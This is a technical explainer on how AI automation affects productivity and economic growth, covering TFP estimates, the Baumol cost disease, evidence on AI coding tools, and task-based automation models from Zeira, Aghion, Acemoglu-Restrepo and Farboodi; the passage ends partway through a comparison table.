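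The estimates of cost savings come from experiments with early tools. ChatGPT made writing tasks 40 per cent faster, and an AI assistant made customer service agents 14 per cent more productive in their first month with it. Acemoglu averages these two gains to get 27 per cent. Aghion and Bunel get an average of 40 per cent by using the agents' later gain of about 25 per cent and adding an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent.

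Both estimates count a productivity gain as an equal percentage saving in cost, which slightly overstates the saving. If a worker does 40 per cent more in an hour, the labour cost of each piece of work falls by 29 per cent, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. With that figure, Aghion and Bunel's estimate falls from 0.68 to about 0.5 percentage points a year, a small change compared with the disagreement over exposure.

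Aghion and Bunel treat 0.68 points as the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24, depending on which published studies one trusts. They also estimate by analogy that the gain would be 0.8 points if AI matches the computer boom in the United States and 1.3 points if it matches electrification in Europe. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviews several projections and arrives at 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States, well above Acemoglu's estimate. All of these estimates cover the production of existing goods and services and exclude the effects of faster research, which a later section discusses.

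### What newer AI does to the inputs

AI progress since 2024 raises all three disputed inputs. The experiments behind the cost-savings estimate tested chatbots and autocomplete, while current systems can carry out whole assignments on their own. Jones mentioned in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had outperformed every human on a two-hour coding exam that its developer, Anthropic, gives to applicants. A task out of reach for the models of 2023 may now count as exposed, and as AI gets cheaper, more of the exposed tasks become worth automating. Acemoglu's formula still holds, but his inputs describe the technology of 2023 and are now hard to defend as a ten-year forecast.

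Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, give a sense of how far the inputs could move. They set out three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities, with a labour share of 60 per cent in each:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
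| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, except that its gain takes six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI alone adds more to TFP each year than the US economy usually gains from all sources. Hulten's formula, with the 123 per cent gain entered as its natural logarithm (0.8), would give 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4 per cent, slightly more than the full model's 13.4 per cent. Weak links reduce the gain so little here because AI does only 30 per cent of the work (50 per cent of tasks times 60 per cent use) and slightly more than doubles productivity on it.

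These are gains in TFP. GDP rises by more because automation makes additional machines and software worth buying, and this extra capital also produces output. In the substantial scenario, a TFP gain of about 3 per cent comes with GDP 8.3 per cent higher than it would be without AI.

### From code to released software

The software industry shows how much the measured gain depends on where one measures it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when these tools were less common, and compared what the two did next.

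AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take an assignment and work on it alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small batches of changes that developers record, by about 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents to 180 per cent.

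The increase shrinks at every stage between writing code and publishing a program:

| Stage | Activity with all three tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, since people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to publish. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, even lower than the σ of Jones and Tonetti.

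A gain of 180 per cent would exceed the figure in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, while 30 per cent is below the figure in their modest one. Hulten's formula works with either gain, as long as the 180 per cent is multiplied by the share of income spent on writing code and the 30 per cent by the share spent on finished software. If finished software is 2 per cent of GDP, producing 30 per cent more of it with the same resources would give a one-time increase in output of a little over half a per cent. Multiplying the 180 per cent by the share for finished software would overstate the effect several times over, which is an easy mistake to make when an experiment covers only one step of a job.

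The bottleneck has also eased as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, a third of the effect of all three generations together. In Demirer and colleagues' model, autocomplete helps only with writing code, whereas agents also take over some of the later steps. They estimated the elasticity while people did most of the reviewing, so it is weak evidence of what happens once AI does that too.

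A count of releases also doesn't measure output, since one release may contain many more features than another, and the study had only indirect measures of quality. It relied mainly on public projects and missed most of the software that companies write for their own use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so they may have done so just as they were getting busier. Careful matching can't fully rule this out, although placebo tests with coding tools that don't use AI support the results.

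Evidence on the use of finished software points to a smaller gain. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in one. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing fraction never attracts even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to attract users.

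## How spending shifts toward the sectors that improve slowly

Automation changes both the growth rates of sectors and their weights in the growth sum. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices usually fall. Unless people buy enough extra to offset the lower prices, the sector's share of their spending shrinks. That share goes to sectors that improve more slowly, so total growth falls even if every sector keeps growing at its old rate. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

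In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) distinguished two kinds of activity by the role labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to an end. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians half an hour each, or two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not want a version that took less.

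Suppose productivity rises by 2 per cent a year in factories and not at all in music. Wages rise by 2 per cent a year in both, since otherwise musicians would eventually leave for the factories. The labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same, because the fewer hours needed to make it offset the higher wages. The labour cost of a concert rises by 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 years, because a concert still takes as many hours of work.

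What happens next depends on the buyers. If they always spend the same fraction of their income on each product, the shares stay constant, but the number of concerts per air conditioner shrinks toward zero. If buyers insist on the same proportions as before, workers have to keep moving from factories into music. Baumol thought that higher education and retailing were close to this second case, because people went on buying them as costs rose, while handmade pottery and the running of stately homes had shrunk to a luxury trade or almost vanished. With fixed proportions and a constant workforce, growth after t years is

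g = r ÷ (1 + Ke^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the factories and K is the number of musicians per factory worker at the start. If r is 2 per cent and the workforce starts out evenly split, the economy grows by 1 per cent in the first year, by 0.54 per cent after 50 years and by 0.24 per cent after 100.

A worker's wage in this economy buys 2 per cent more air conditioners every year, but never any more concerts. Income measured in air conditioners therefore grows steadily while real GDP growth slows. This difference helps explain an apparent conflict in the theory. Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, derived conditions under which total output grows at a constant rate even as workers who make consumption goods move toward the slowest-improving sector. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the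 Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, point out that many such models get constant growth by measuring GDP in units of a single good. Growth slows in these models too if GDP is measured the way statistical agencies measure it.

### From quantities to shares

The CES formula shows how fast the weights move. In competitive markets, the price of a good equals what one more unit of it adds to the total. For two goods this gives

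p₁ ÷ p₂ = (α₁ ÷ α₂) × (Y₁ ÷ Y₂)^(−1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by Y₁ ÷ Y₂ turns the ratio of prices into a ratio of spending, which is also the ratio of the two shares:

s₁ ÷ s₂ = (α₁ ÷ α₂) × (Y₁ ÷ Y₂)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is −1 at σ = 0.5, zero at σ = 1 and 0.5 at σ = 2. If the first good becomes four times as abundant relative to the second, relative spending on it falls to a quarter of its earlier level at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1 and doubles at σ = 2.

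Now take two sectors that start with half of all spending each. Output of the fast sector grows by 10 per cent a year and output of the slow one by 1 per cent, with continuous compounding:

| Year | Fast sector's share, σ = 0.5 | Total growth, σ = 0.5 | Total growth, σ = 1 | Fast sector's share, σ = 2 | Total growth, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 61% | 6.5% |
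| 20 | 14% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 71% | 7.4% |
| 30 | 6% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 79% | 8.1% |

Each sector grows at the same rate in all three cases, but after 30 years total output is 2.5 times its starting level at σ = 0.5, 5.2 times at σ = 1 and 8 times at σ = 2. Automating the same sector in the same way can therefore slow total growth or speed it up, depending on σ.

The shares also determine where faster progress would add most to total growth. By year 30 at σ = 0.5, doubling the fast sector's growth from 10 to 20 per cent would add about 0.6 percentage points to total growth, while doubling the slow sector's from 1 to 2 per cent would add more than 0.9.

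The table fixes the growth of each sector's output, whereas Baumol fixed the growth of productivity and let workers move. If labour is the only input, a good's relative price falls exactly as fast as its relative productivity rises, and buyers respond according to σ. With A for productivity, the ratio of shares then moves in proportion to

(A₁ ÷ A₂)^(σ−1)

If productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in one sector and 1 per cent in the other, total growth after 30 years is 2.9 per cent at σ = 0.5. This is well above the 1.6 per cent in the table because workers who leave the fast sector add to output in the slow one. The slowdown is therefore milder when people can change jobs easily, but it has the same cause. At σ = 2, workers move into the fast sector instead, and growth reaches 9.4 per cent. Setting σ to zero gives Baumol's case of fixed proportions.

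### How large the drag has been in the United States

To measure the effect, Duernecker and colleagues took the TFP growth of 63 US industries from 1949 to 2019 and added it up twice, once with each industry's actual share of output and once with the shares frozen at their 1948–52 average. The difference is the growth lost because the economy's composition changed:

| Period | Actual TFP growth per year | With the old shares | Drag |
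|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.09 points |
| 1959–69 | 1.10% | 1.30% | 0.21 points |
| 1969–79 | 0.35% | 0.53% | 0.17 points |
| 1979–89 | 0.28% | 0.76% | 0.48 points |
| 1989–99 | 0.50% | 0.84% | 0.34 points |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25% | 0.51% | 0.26 points |
| 2009–19 | 0.48% | 0.61% | 0.13 points |
| 1949–2019 | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 points |

Without the 0.24-point drag, TFP would have been 18 per cent higher by 2019. The drag on output per unit of labour was 0.16 points.

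William Nordhaus had made a similar estimate in 2008 with government data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. He found a drag of 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues say their figure is lower partly because their data include recent decades, when the drag was weak, and because they adjust hours of work for workers' skills. They also compare the old mix of industries with the actual mix in each year, whereas Nordhaus compared it with the final mix, which exaggerates the effect in the years in between.

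All such estimates depend on how well statisticians measure services. Measured productivity in restaurants and bars has fallen by half a per cent a year since the 1940s. This may be because expensive restaurants with more staff per meal have replaced cheap ones, and statisticians count the extra staff but miss the improvement in quality. If services have improved more than the data show, the true drag on growth is smaller than estimated.

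At first sight, the Baumol effect seems to explain almost none of the slowdown in growth in another calculation. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, divided the private economy into 16 sectors and found that total output grew by 4.3 per cent a year in 1950–66 and 2.0 per cent in 2001–18. (These figures include growth in the workforce, so they vary more than income per person.) The slowdown looks much the same when the sectors' shares are held constant. Growth falls from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent with the average shares of the first 15 years, and from 4.6 to 2.0 per cent with those of the last 15.

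However, this test applies different weights to the growth of output, and a sector's output can grow simply because workers move into it. In education and health, for example, output grew by 3.4 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the economy as a whole, because labour input grew by 3.3 per cent a year, while TFP fell by 0.3 per cent a year. Giving the sector more weight lowers TFP growth but not measured output growth. Frozen output weights are therefore a poor test of Baumol's argument, which is about productivity.

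The two studies largely agree about the long slowdown. In the table above, TFP growth fell by 0.52 percentage points between the 1950s and the 2010s. It would have fallen by 0.47 points with the old shares, so nearly all of the decline happened within industries. The Baumol effect mattered much more from the 1950s to the 1980s, when it accounted for over half of the fall in TFP growth.

Foerster and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the long-run changes in GDP growth to developments in particular sectors and the rest to forces common to all sectors. Construction lowered trend growth by about 1 percentage point between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods, which include computers and machinery, lowered it by almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018.

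These effects are surprisingly large for sectors of that size. Durable goods make up only 13 per cent of output, but an extra percentage point of growth from TFP and labour there eventually raises GDP growth by 0.42 points, because other sectors invest in the machines it makes. In the simplest version of the model, one sector makes all the capital goods, and an extra point of growth there adds

s + α ÷ (1 − α)

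points to GDP growth, where s is the sector's share and α is here the capital share. If α is a third, the second term alone is 0.5. A sector that makes capital goods can therefore matter a great deal for growth even after its share of output has become small.

### Why the drag may fade

Most of the past drag came from the shift from goods to services. Goods are now only about a fifth of the US economy, so little of that shift remains, and shifts among services matter more. Duernecker and colleagues call services with above-average productivity growth "progressive" and the others "stagnant". Output per unit of labour grew by 2.35 per cent a year in the progressive group, which includes telecommunications and wholesale trade, and by 0.33 per cent in the stagnant group, which includes hospitals, schools and law firms.

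Stagnant services gained share of service output until the 1970s, but then their share levelled off, just as their relative price began to rise faster. If progressive and stagnant services were complements, the stagnant share would have kept growing as the relative price rose. Duernecker and colleagues conclude that the two are substitutes, with σ above 1, even though goods and services as a whole are complements.

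They attribute the earlier gains to rising incomes. In a survey of household spending from 1999 to 2015, 1 per cent more income was associated with about 0.75 per cent more spending on goods and 1.1 per cent more on stagnant services. The CES formula above has no such income effect, so anyone who uses it to infer σ from the long shift toward services will mistake some of the effect of rising incomes for complementarity and underestimate σ.

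When buyers can substitute away from stagnant services, those services can take over the economy only if their productivity grows fast enough. The slower they improve, the more their relative price rises and the more buyers turn to alternatives. Growth therefore can't fall to zero in this model, and its simulations show a smaller drag on growth in the future than in the past. This result may not hold in other countries. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the drag to fade quickly in the United States, but not in the European Union, where some stagnant services are expanding strongly.

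### The falling income share of computers

Computers have improved faster than almost anything else people buy, so they are a good test of whether spending shifts toward sectors that improve slowly. Their share of income rose during the dot-com boom but has since fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, which Jones reads as a sign of weak links.

But the share has fallen much less than the simple formula would predict. If computing power had become 100 times as abundant relative to everything else after 2000, a σ of 0.5 would have reduced its share from 4.3 to about 0.04 per cent. With the same increase in abundance, a fall to only 3.0 per cent would imply a σ of just over 0.9, close to the value of 1 at which shares stay constant.

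The alternative is that σ really is low but people kept finding new tasks for computers. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how the two forces combine for capital as a whole. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour,

capital share ÷ labour share = (β ÷ (1−β))^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

At σ = 0.5, doubling capital per worker halves this ratio. If machines previously did half of all tasks, raising β to 59 per cent restores the ratio. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between automation, which raises the share, and falling prices, which lower it.

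On this reading, new uses for computers raised their share of income faster than falling prices lowered it in the late 1990s, and the opposite has been true since. The income share of computers is therefore compatible with a σ of 0.3 and a steady flow of new uses, or with a σ of 0.9 and hardly any new uses. The share could also rise again if AI creates enough new uses for computers.

### When the shift does not slow growth

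Baumol's musicians sell to the public, but the main customers for many slow-improving services are other firms. In *Must the growth rate decline?* (2001), the economist Nicholas Oulton argued that a shift toward such services can raise total productivity growth, provided their own productivity is growing at all.

The reason is that the Domar weights from the previous section can add up to more than 1. Suppose an economy's only final product is cars. Carmakers' productivity rises by 2 per cent a year, and they buy engineering services from firms whose productivity rises by 1 per cent. If sales of those services equal 20 per cent of GDP, total TFP grows by 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.2 per cent. If carmakers outsource more of the work and those sales rise to 40 per cent of GDP, growth increases to 2.4 per cent, even though workers have moved from the faster sector to the slower one. Carmakers' productivity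 still rises by 2 per cent, and a larger share of what they buy now comes from a sector that is also improving.

Oulton's logic is sound, but the effect he describes has probably been modest in the United States. In Foerster and colleagues' data, labour grew fastest in professional and business services, which are also the largest outside supplier of inputs to durable goods. Yet TFP in these services grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year, and in finance, insurance and commercial real estate it did not grow. Expanding such services can't add much to total growth until they improve faster.

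Some products also gain share as they get cheaper, as computers did between 1985 and 1995. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly. The horn quintet still takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, but a recording can reach millions of listeners. He was more doubtful about teaching, where he expected firm limits on class size unless the whole approach changed. AI tutors could be such a change. If parents accept them in place of some teachers, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is high and the cheaper option gains share. If parents want AI tutors only in addition to the same number of teachers, the Baumol effect continues.

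Past estimates of σ are most useful for predicting the effects of AI that speeds up some tasks and leaves many others unchanged. In the share formula, σ matters only when relative quantities change. If AI and robots made every task grow faster by the same amount, no share would change and total growth would rise by that amount, whatever σ is.

Between these extremes, growth depends heavily on how many tasks stay slow. In the two-sector example at σ = 0.5, suppose the fast tasks start with 95 per cent of spending instead of half. Total growth then starts at 9.6 per cent and takes 33 years to fall to about 5.5 per cent, the even split's starting rate. Over those 33 years, output grows to 14 times its starting level, compared with 2.6 times for the even split. After another 33 years, growth is down to 1.4 per cent, so even a small remainder of slow tasks eventually holds down total growth. Estimates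 of σ help predict how quickly that happens, but not how large the remainder will be.

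## How a stream of automations can produce steady growth

The slow part of an economy can shrink as automation moves one task after another from people to machines. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, machines, and economic growth*, built a growth model around this process to help explain the gap between rich and poor countries. A machine that replaces an hour of labour for $10 is worth buying where wages are $30 an hour, but not where they are $3. Highly productive countries have higher wages, so they mechanise first and pull further ahead.

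Aghion and colleagues use a simple version of the model to ask what automation does to growth over time. Tasks combine with σ = 1, and each task uses either labour or capital. If machines do a fraction α of the tasks, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is all technology other than automation. In competitive markets, α is also the capital share. Suppose the workforce is constant and A grows at the rate g. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

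growth = g + α × growth

and therefore

growth = g ÷ (1−α)

Growth exceeds g because people invest part of any extra output in machines, which produce more output. The more tasks machines can do, the stronger this feedback is. If g is 1 per cent, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, by 2 per cent when they do half and by 10 per cent when they do nine-tenths.

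By this formula, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and the capital share. Yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, and in 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed their stability among the basic facts of growth. Since the early 1950s, the capital share has risen as the labour share fell from 65 to 54 per cent of nonfarm business output. With a constant g, this should have raised growth from 2 to 2.4 per cent a year. Growth did not rise, so either g fell or the model is wrong about how tasks combine.

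### The same workers on fewer tasks

Aghion and colleagues keep the tasks but make them weak links, with σ below 1. Take an economy with 100 tasks, 200 machines and 50 workers, in which one machine does as much of a task as one worker. Machines do half of the tasks, so each of those gets four machines and each of the others gets one worker. At σ = 0.5, with β as the fraction of tasks that machines do, output follows from

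1/Y = β ÷ (machines per task) + (1−β) ÷ (workers per task)

Now let machines take over ten more tasks, and afterwards let the number of machines double:

| | At the start | Ten more tasks automated | Twice as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by machines | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Machines per automated task | 4 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Workers per human task | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Output | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.44 |
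| Capital share | 20% | 36% | 22% |

Automation spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer. Output rises by 25 per cent because labour was the scarce input, and each remaining human task now gets more of it. If each automated task had fewer machines than each human task had workers, automating more tasks would reduce output. Aghion and colleagues call it surprising that automation works like improving labour while diluting capital.

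The capital share first jumps, because machines do more of the work, and then drops back as machines become more plentiful. Doubling the number of machines raises output by only 22 per cent, since the human tasks still limit the total.

To see how this leads to steady growth, suppose machines are so abundant that only the human tasks hold output back. With L now measured as workers per task across the whole economy, each human task gets L ÷ (1−β) workers, and

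Y = L ÷ (1−β)²

Cutting the human tasks from 10 to 5 per cent of the total quadruples output. Each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and only half as many tasks are left to act as bottlenecks. For any σ below 1,

Y = L × (1 ÷ (1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent is the same as in Baqaee and Farhi's case of an economy where labour moves freely between uses. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, then 1−β shrinks at the rate x and

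growth of output per person = x ÷ (1−σ)

An automation rate of 1.7 per cent and a σ of 0.3 give growth of 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. With σ = 0.5, the same automation rate gives 3.4 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent requires an automation rate of 1.4 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 1 per cent at σ = 0.5. The formula holds in the long run even if machines aren't infinitely abundant, as long as investment makes capital grow as fast as output.

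### How labour keeps most of the income

In the long run, investment has to replace worn-out machines and also expand the capital stock at the rate of output. This fixes the amount of capital relative to output:

capital ÷ output = investment rate ÷ (growth + depreciation)

If the economy invests 20 per cent of output, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year and grows by 2 per cent, capital settles at 0.20 ÷ 0.07, or 2.86 times annual output. At σ = 0.5, and with one unit of capital doing one unit of a task, the capital share is β² × output ÷ capital. As β approaches 1, the share approaches 1 ÷ 2.86, or 35 per cent. Simulations by Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and also end with a capital share of around a third.

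The table follows such an economy from the point where machines do half of the tasks. Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and capital stays at 2.86 times output throughout:

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Output per person (start = 1) | Growth that year | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.8% | 9% |
| 69 | 75% | 3.5 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 161 | 90% | 20 | 1.9% | 28% |
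| 391 | 99% | 1,800 | 2.0% | 34% |

After 391 years, people do 1 per cent of the tasks but still earn 66 per cent of all income. Those tasks are essential and very scarce, so their price is extremely high. This is the Baumol effect, which here supports wages as well as slowing growth.

The growth of 1.8 per cent in year 0 is an average of very different parts. In tasks that people continue to do, output rises by 1 per cent a year, because workers released from other tasks join them. These tasks take 91 per cent of spending and add 0.91 percentage points. In tasks that machines already do, output rises by 0.8 per cent, which adds 0.07 points. The remaining 0.83 points come from the half a per cent of all tasks that switch during the year. Output of a switching task increases about tenfold, its price falls by 99 per cent and spending on it falls by 90 per cent. (The 0.83 points assume that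 statisticians follow the price down in small steps, as chaining does when prices fall gradually.)

Each task therefore has one burst of rapid growth, after which its weight is small. Total growth stays steady because other tasks are growing rapidly by then. Aghion and colleagues suggest that farming and manufacturing, whose shares of GDP have fallen in many countries, may have followed this pattern.

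The low capital share depends on the model's awkward assumption that automation technology arrives at a fixed pace, however much firms would save by using it. If the last 1 per cent of tasks accounts for two-thirds of income at σ = 0.5, one unit of a human task must cost about 36,000 times as much as one unit of a machine task. Firms would gain enormously from automating the human task, but in the model they must wait for the technology. The assumption matters less over the next few decades, because the cost gap is much smaller while people still do many tasks. Over centuries, such large savings would very likely attract more research into automation.

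### When the automation rate changes

A constant x means that machines take over fewer tasks each year. In the table, they take over 40 per cent of all tasks in the first 161 years but only 9 per cent in the following 230. Aghion and colleagues assume this pattern rather than deriving it from firms' decisions, so their result explains steady growth by steady automation but doesn't explain why automation should be steady. They say economists don't know enough about automation to predict whether it will outpace the fall in the relative price of what machines make.

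If the rate doubles to 2 per cent in year 0, growth immediately jumps from 1.8 to about 3.5 per cent, and it later approaches 4 per cent as capital builds up. The long-run results for other rates, with the same investment rate and σ = 0.5, are:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 4% | 45% |
| 3% | 6% | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 75% |
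| 7.5% or more | 15% | 100% |

Above a rate of 7.5 per cent, machines rather than people become the scarce input. The economy can't build them fast enough to use all the new opportunities to automate, so investment limits growth. Investing 20 per cent of output, minus 5 per cent depreciation, leaves growth of 15 per cent. Aghion and colleagues credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with working out that the capital share goes to 100 per cent when automation is fast enough. The threshold depends on how productive machines are and how much people invest, and people might invest more if the return on capital were higher.

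Growth also rises if machines take over a constant number of tasks each year instead of a constant fraction of those people still do. Suppose machines take over half a per cent of all tasks every year, starting when people and machines each do half. The proportional rate x, the share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, is 1 per cent at first, 2 per cent after 50 years and 10 per cent after 90, when people do only a twentieth of all tasks. After a century, people have no tasks left. Growth can therefore accelerate rapidly as the last tasks are automated.

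If some tasks stay with people permanently, growth eventually falls to zero unless there is other technical progress. In the example, if automation stops at 90 per cent of tasks, output per person can rise by at most another 40 per cent, however many machines the economy builds.

### New tasks for people

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain the stable capital share differently. Researchers in their model can either automate existing tasks or invent new tasks that people do at first. If an economy has 100 tasks and automates one more each year, people eventually have nothing left to do. But if each year one new human task also appears and one old machine task becomes obsolete, the fraction of tasks that people do stays the same. Growth comes from the new tasks, in which labour is more productive than in the old ones.

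Profits can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. When automation runs ahead, it raises productivity by more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Replacing more workers then becomes less profitable, and inventing new tasks for them becomes more profitable. Research shifts toward new tasks until the two flows match again. Acemoglu and Restrepo can therefore explain why the balance should persist, whereas Aghion and colleagues have to assume the right rate of automation.

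The balance can still break down. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms in the model automate every task. In a research brief of the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say the incentive to create new tasks for humans is not guaranteed to be strong enough in practice.

AI challenges the assumption that people have an advantage in new tasks. Earlier machines had to be designed for each job, so people had years of work in a new occupation before machines could compete. A general-purpose AI system may be able to do a new task as soon as somebody invents it. Inventing tasks would then still increase output but would no longer help labour keep its share of income.

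### Better machines as a counterweight

In the balanced path described so far, automation is the only technical progress, so machines never get better at tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues call this assumption of their model too extreme, since farm machinery kept improving after it was introduced, from ploughs to tractors, combine harvesters and satellite guidance. When machines improve, their output gets cheaper, and if σ is below 1, the capital share falls. If machines keep improving while automation proceeds at a constant rate, the capital share eventually approaches zero.

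Better machines and wider automation can offset each other's effects on the capital share for a while. At σ = 0.5, if capital grows in step with output, a 21 per cent improvement in machines offsets a rise in the automated fraction from 50 to 55 per cent, or from 90 to 99 per cent. Going from 99 to 100 per cent offsets only a 2 per cent improvement. Since the fraction can't rise any further, the two forces can't cancel out forever in this simple model.

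Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, build a fuller model around this balance. According to a theorem by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, growth can be balanced only if technical progress has the same overall effect as making each worker more productive. This has long been a difficulty for growth theory, because most visible progress takes the form of better machines. In Jones and Liu's model, automation and machine improvement can together meet Uzawa's condition, although neither does so alone.

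The framework also helps explain why computers have had a limited effect on total growth. The income share of computers falls unless people keep finding new uses for them, so a slowdown in automation can reduce growth even while chips keep improving quickly.

A constant capital share doesn't by itself guarantee constant growth. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which general technology improves by 2 per cent a year and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps the capital share fixed. In this economy,

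growth of output = growth of technology + β × growth of capital

If capital grows about as fast as output, total growth is around 4 per cent when machines do half of the tasks and around 8 per cent when they do three-quarters. Growth accelerates for the same reason as in Zeira's model, even though tasks are now weak links. Here too, growth would stay steady only if technical progress other than automation slowed down.

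In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues give up exact balance and alternate thirty years of automation with thirty years without any, while technology improves by 0.4 per cent a year throughout. The capital share rises during the periods of automation and falls during the others. At times it is high while growth is slow, roughly as in the United States in recent years. The simulation shows that uneven automation can produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence that this is what happened, because the researchers could choose the timing.

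### Automation that learns from production

AI systems need examples of the work they are supposed to do, and people produce those examples by working. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which this feedback sets the automation rate. Every unit of a task produced adds to the data about that task, and more data make machines better at it, with diminishing returns. Firms use labour or capital, whichever is cheaper.

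If tasks are complements, automation can't stop for good, and in the limit machines do every task. During any pause, machines keep collecting data on the tasks they already do and become ever more productive at them. Their output becomes abundant, so its price collapses and capital becomes cheap relative to labour. Meanwhile, people keep producing data on the tasks that remain. Eventually machines become the cheaper way to do the next task as well, and automation resumes.

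Full automation does not require σ to be below 1. If machine productivity rises with the amount of data to the power η, full automation occurs whenever σ ≤ 1/η. In the numerical examples, η is 0.2, so a task needs 32 times as much data to double machine productivity, and σ can be as high as 5. If σ is above 1/η and some tasks benefit much more from data than others, capital concentrates on the tasks with the most data, automation stays incomplete, and wages grow without limit. If data on each task also help with other tasks, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, full automation occurs for any σ.

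When the amount of capital is fixed and data do not carry over between tasks, the last stretch of automation is slow. The fraction of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so halving the human tasks takes another 15 times as long as the process has already lasted. The proportional automation rate is then about 0.25 ÷ t, or 2.5 per cent after ten years and 0.25 per cent after a hundred. A constant x never emerges.

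Labour's income share shrinks too, unlike in Aghion and colleagues' model, because a human task never becomes thousands of times as expensive as a machine task. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, and data keep machines' productivity from differing too much between tasks. In what Farboodi and colleagues describe as labour training its own replacement, the share of income going to human tasks falls toward zero as their number does, and wages stop growing.

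Adding investment creates a feedback loop in which more data make machines more productive, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines generate more data. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can then become infinite within a finite time, even with σ below 1. Their proof assumes that tasks are identical, that data never lose their value, and that machine productivity has no upper limit. The result shows that weak links restrain growth only while there are tasks machines cannot do, though infinite output is not a literal forecast.

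It also weakens the case for slow automation. A fixed stock of capital is a reasonable assumption for a few years, while chip factories and power plants limit the supply of computing. But the slow final stretch takes decades or centuries, and the economy would build more machines in that time.

The model's treatment of data is plausible for self-driving cars, which collect data as they drive. It fits less well where AI companies pay experts to write examples or let systems practise in simulated offices, because the companies can then produce data on a task before anyone automates it. Farboodi and colleagues regard paying for examples as a temporary way to get started. If the practice remains common, automation could be faster than their model implies, because its pace would depend on how much companies spend on data as well as on how much of each task the economy produces.

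### What faster automation would change

If AI raises the automation rate, these models have different implications for growth and for the capital share:

| Model | Growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Zeira | Rises for good as machines do more tasks | Rises one for one with the fraction of tasks automated |
| Aghion and colleagues | Rises in proportion to the automation rate, until investment limits it | Rises to a higher level, below 100% unless automation is very fast |
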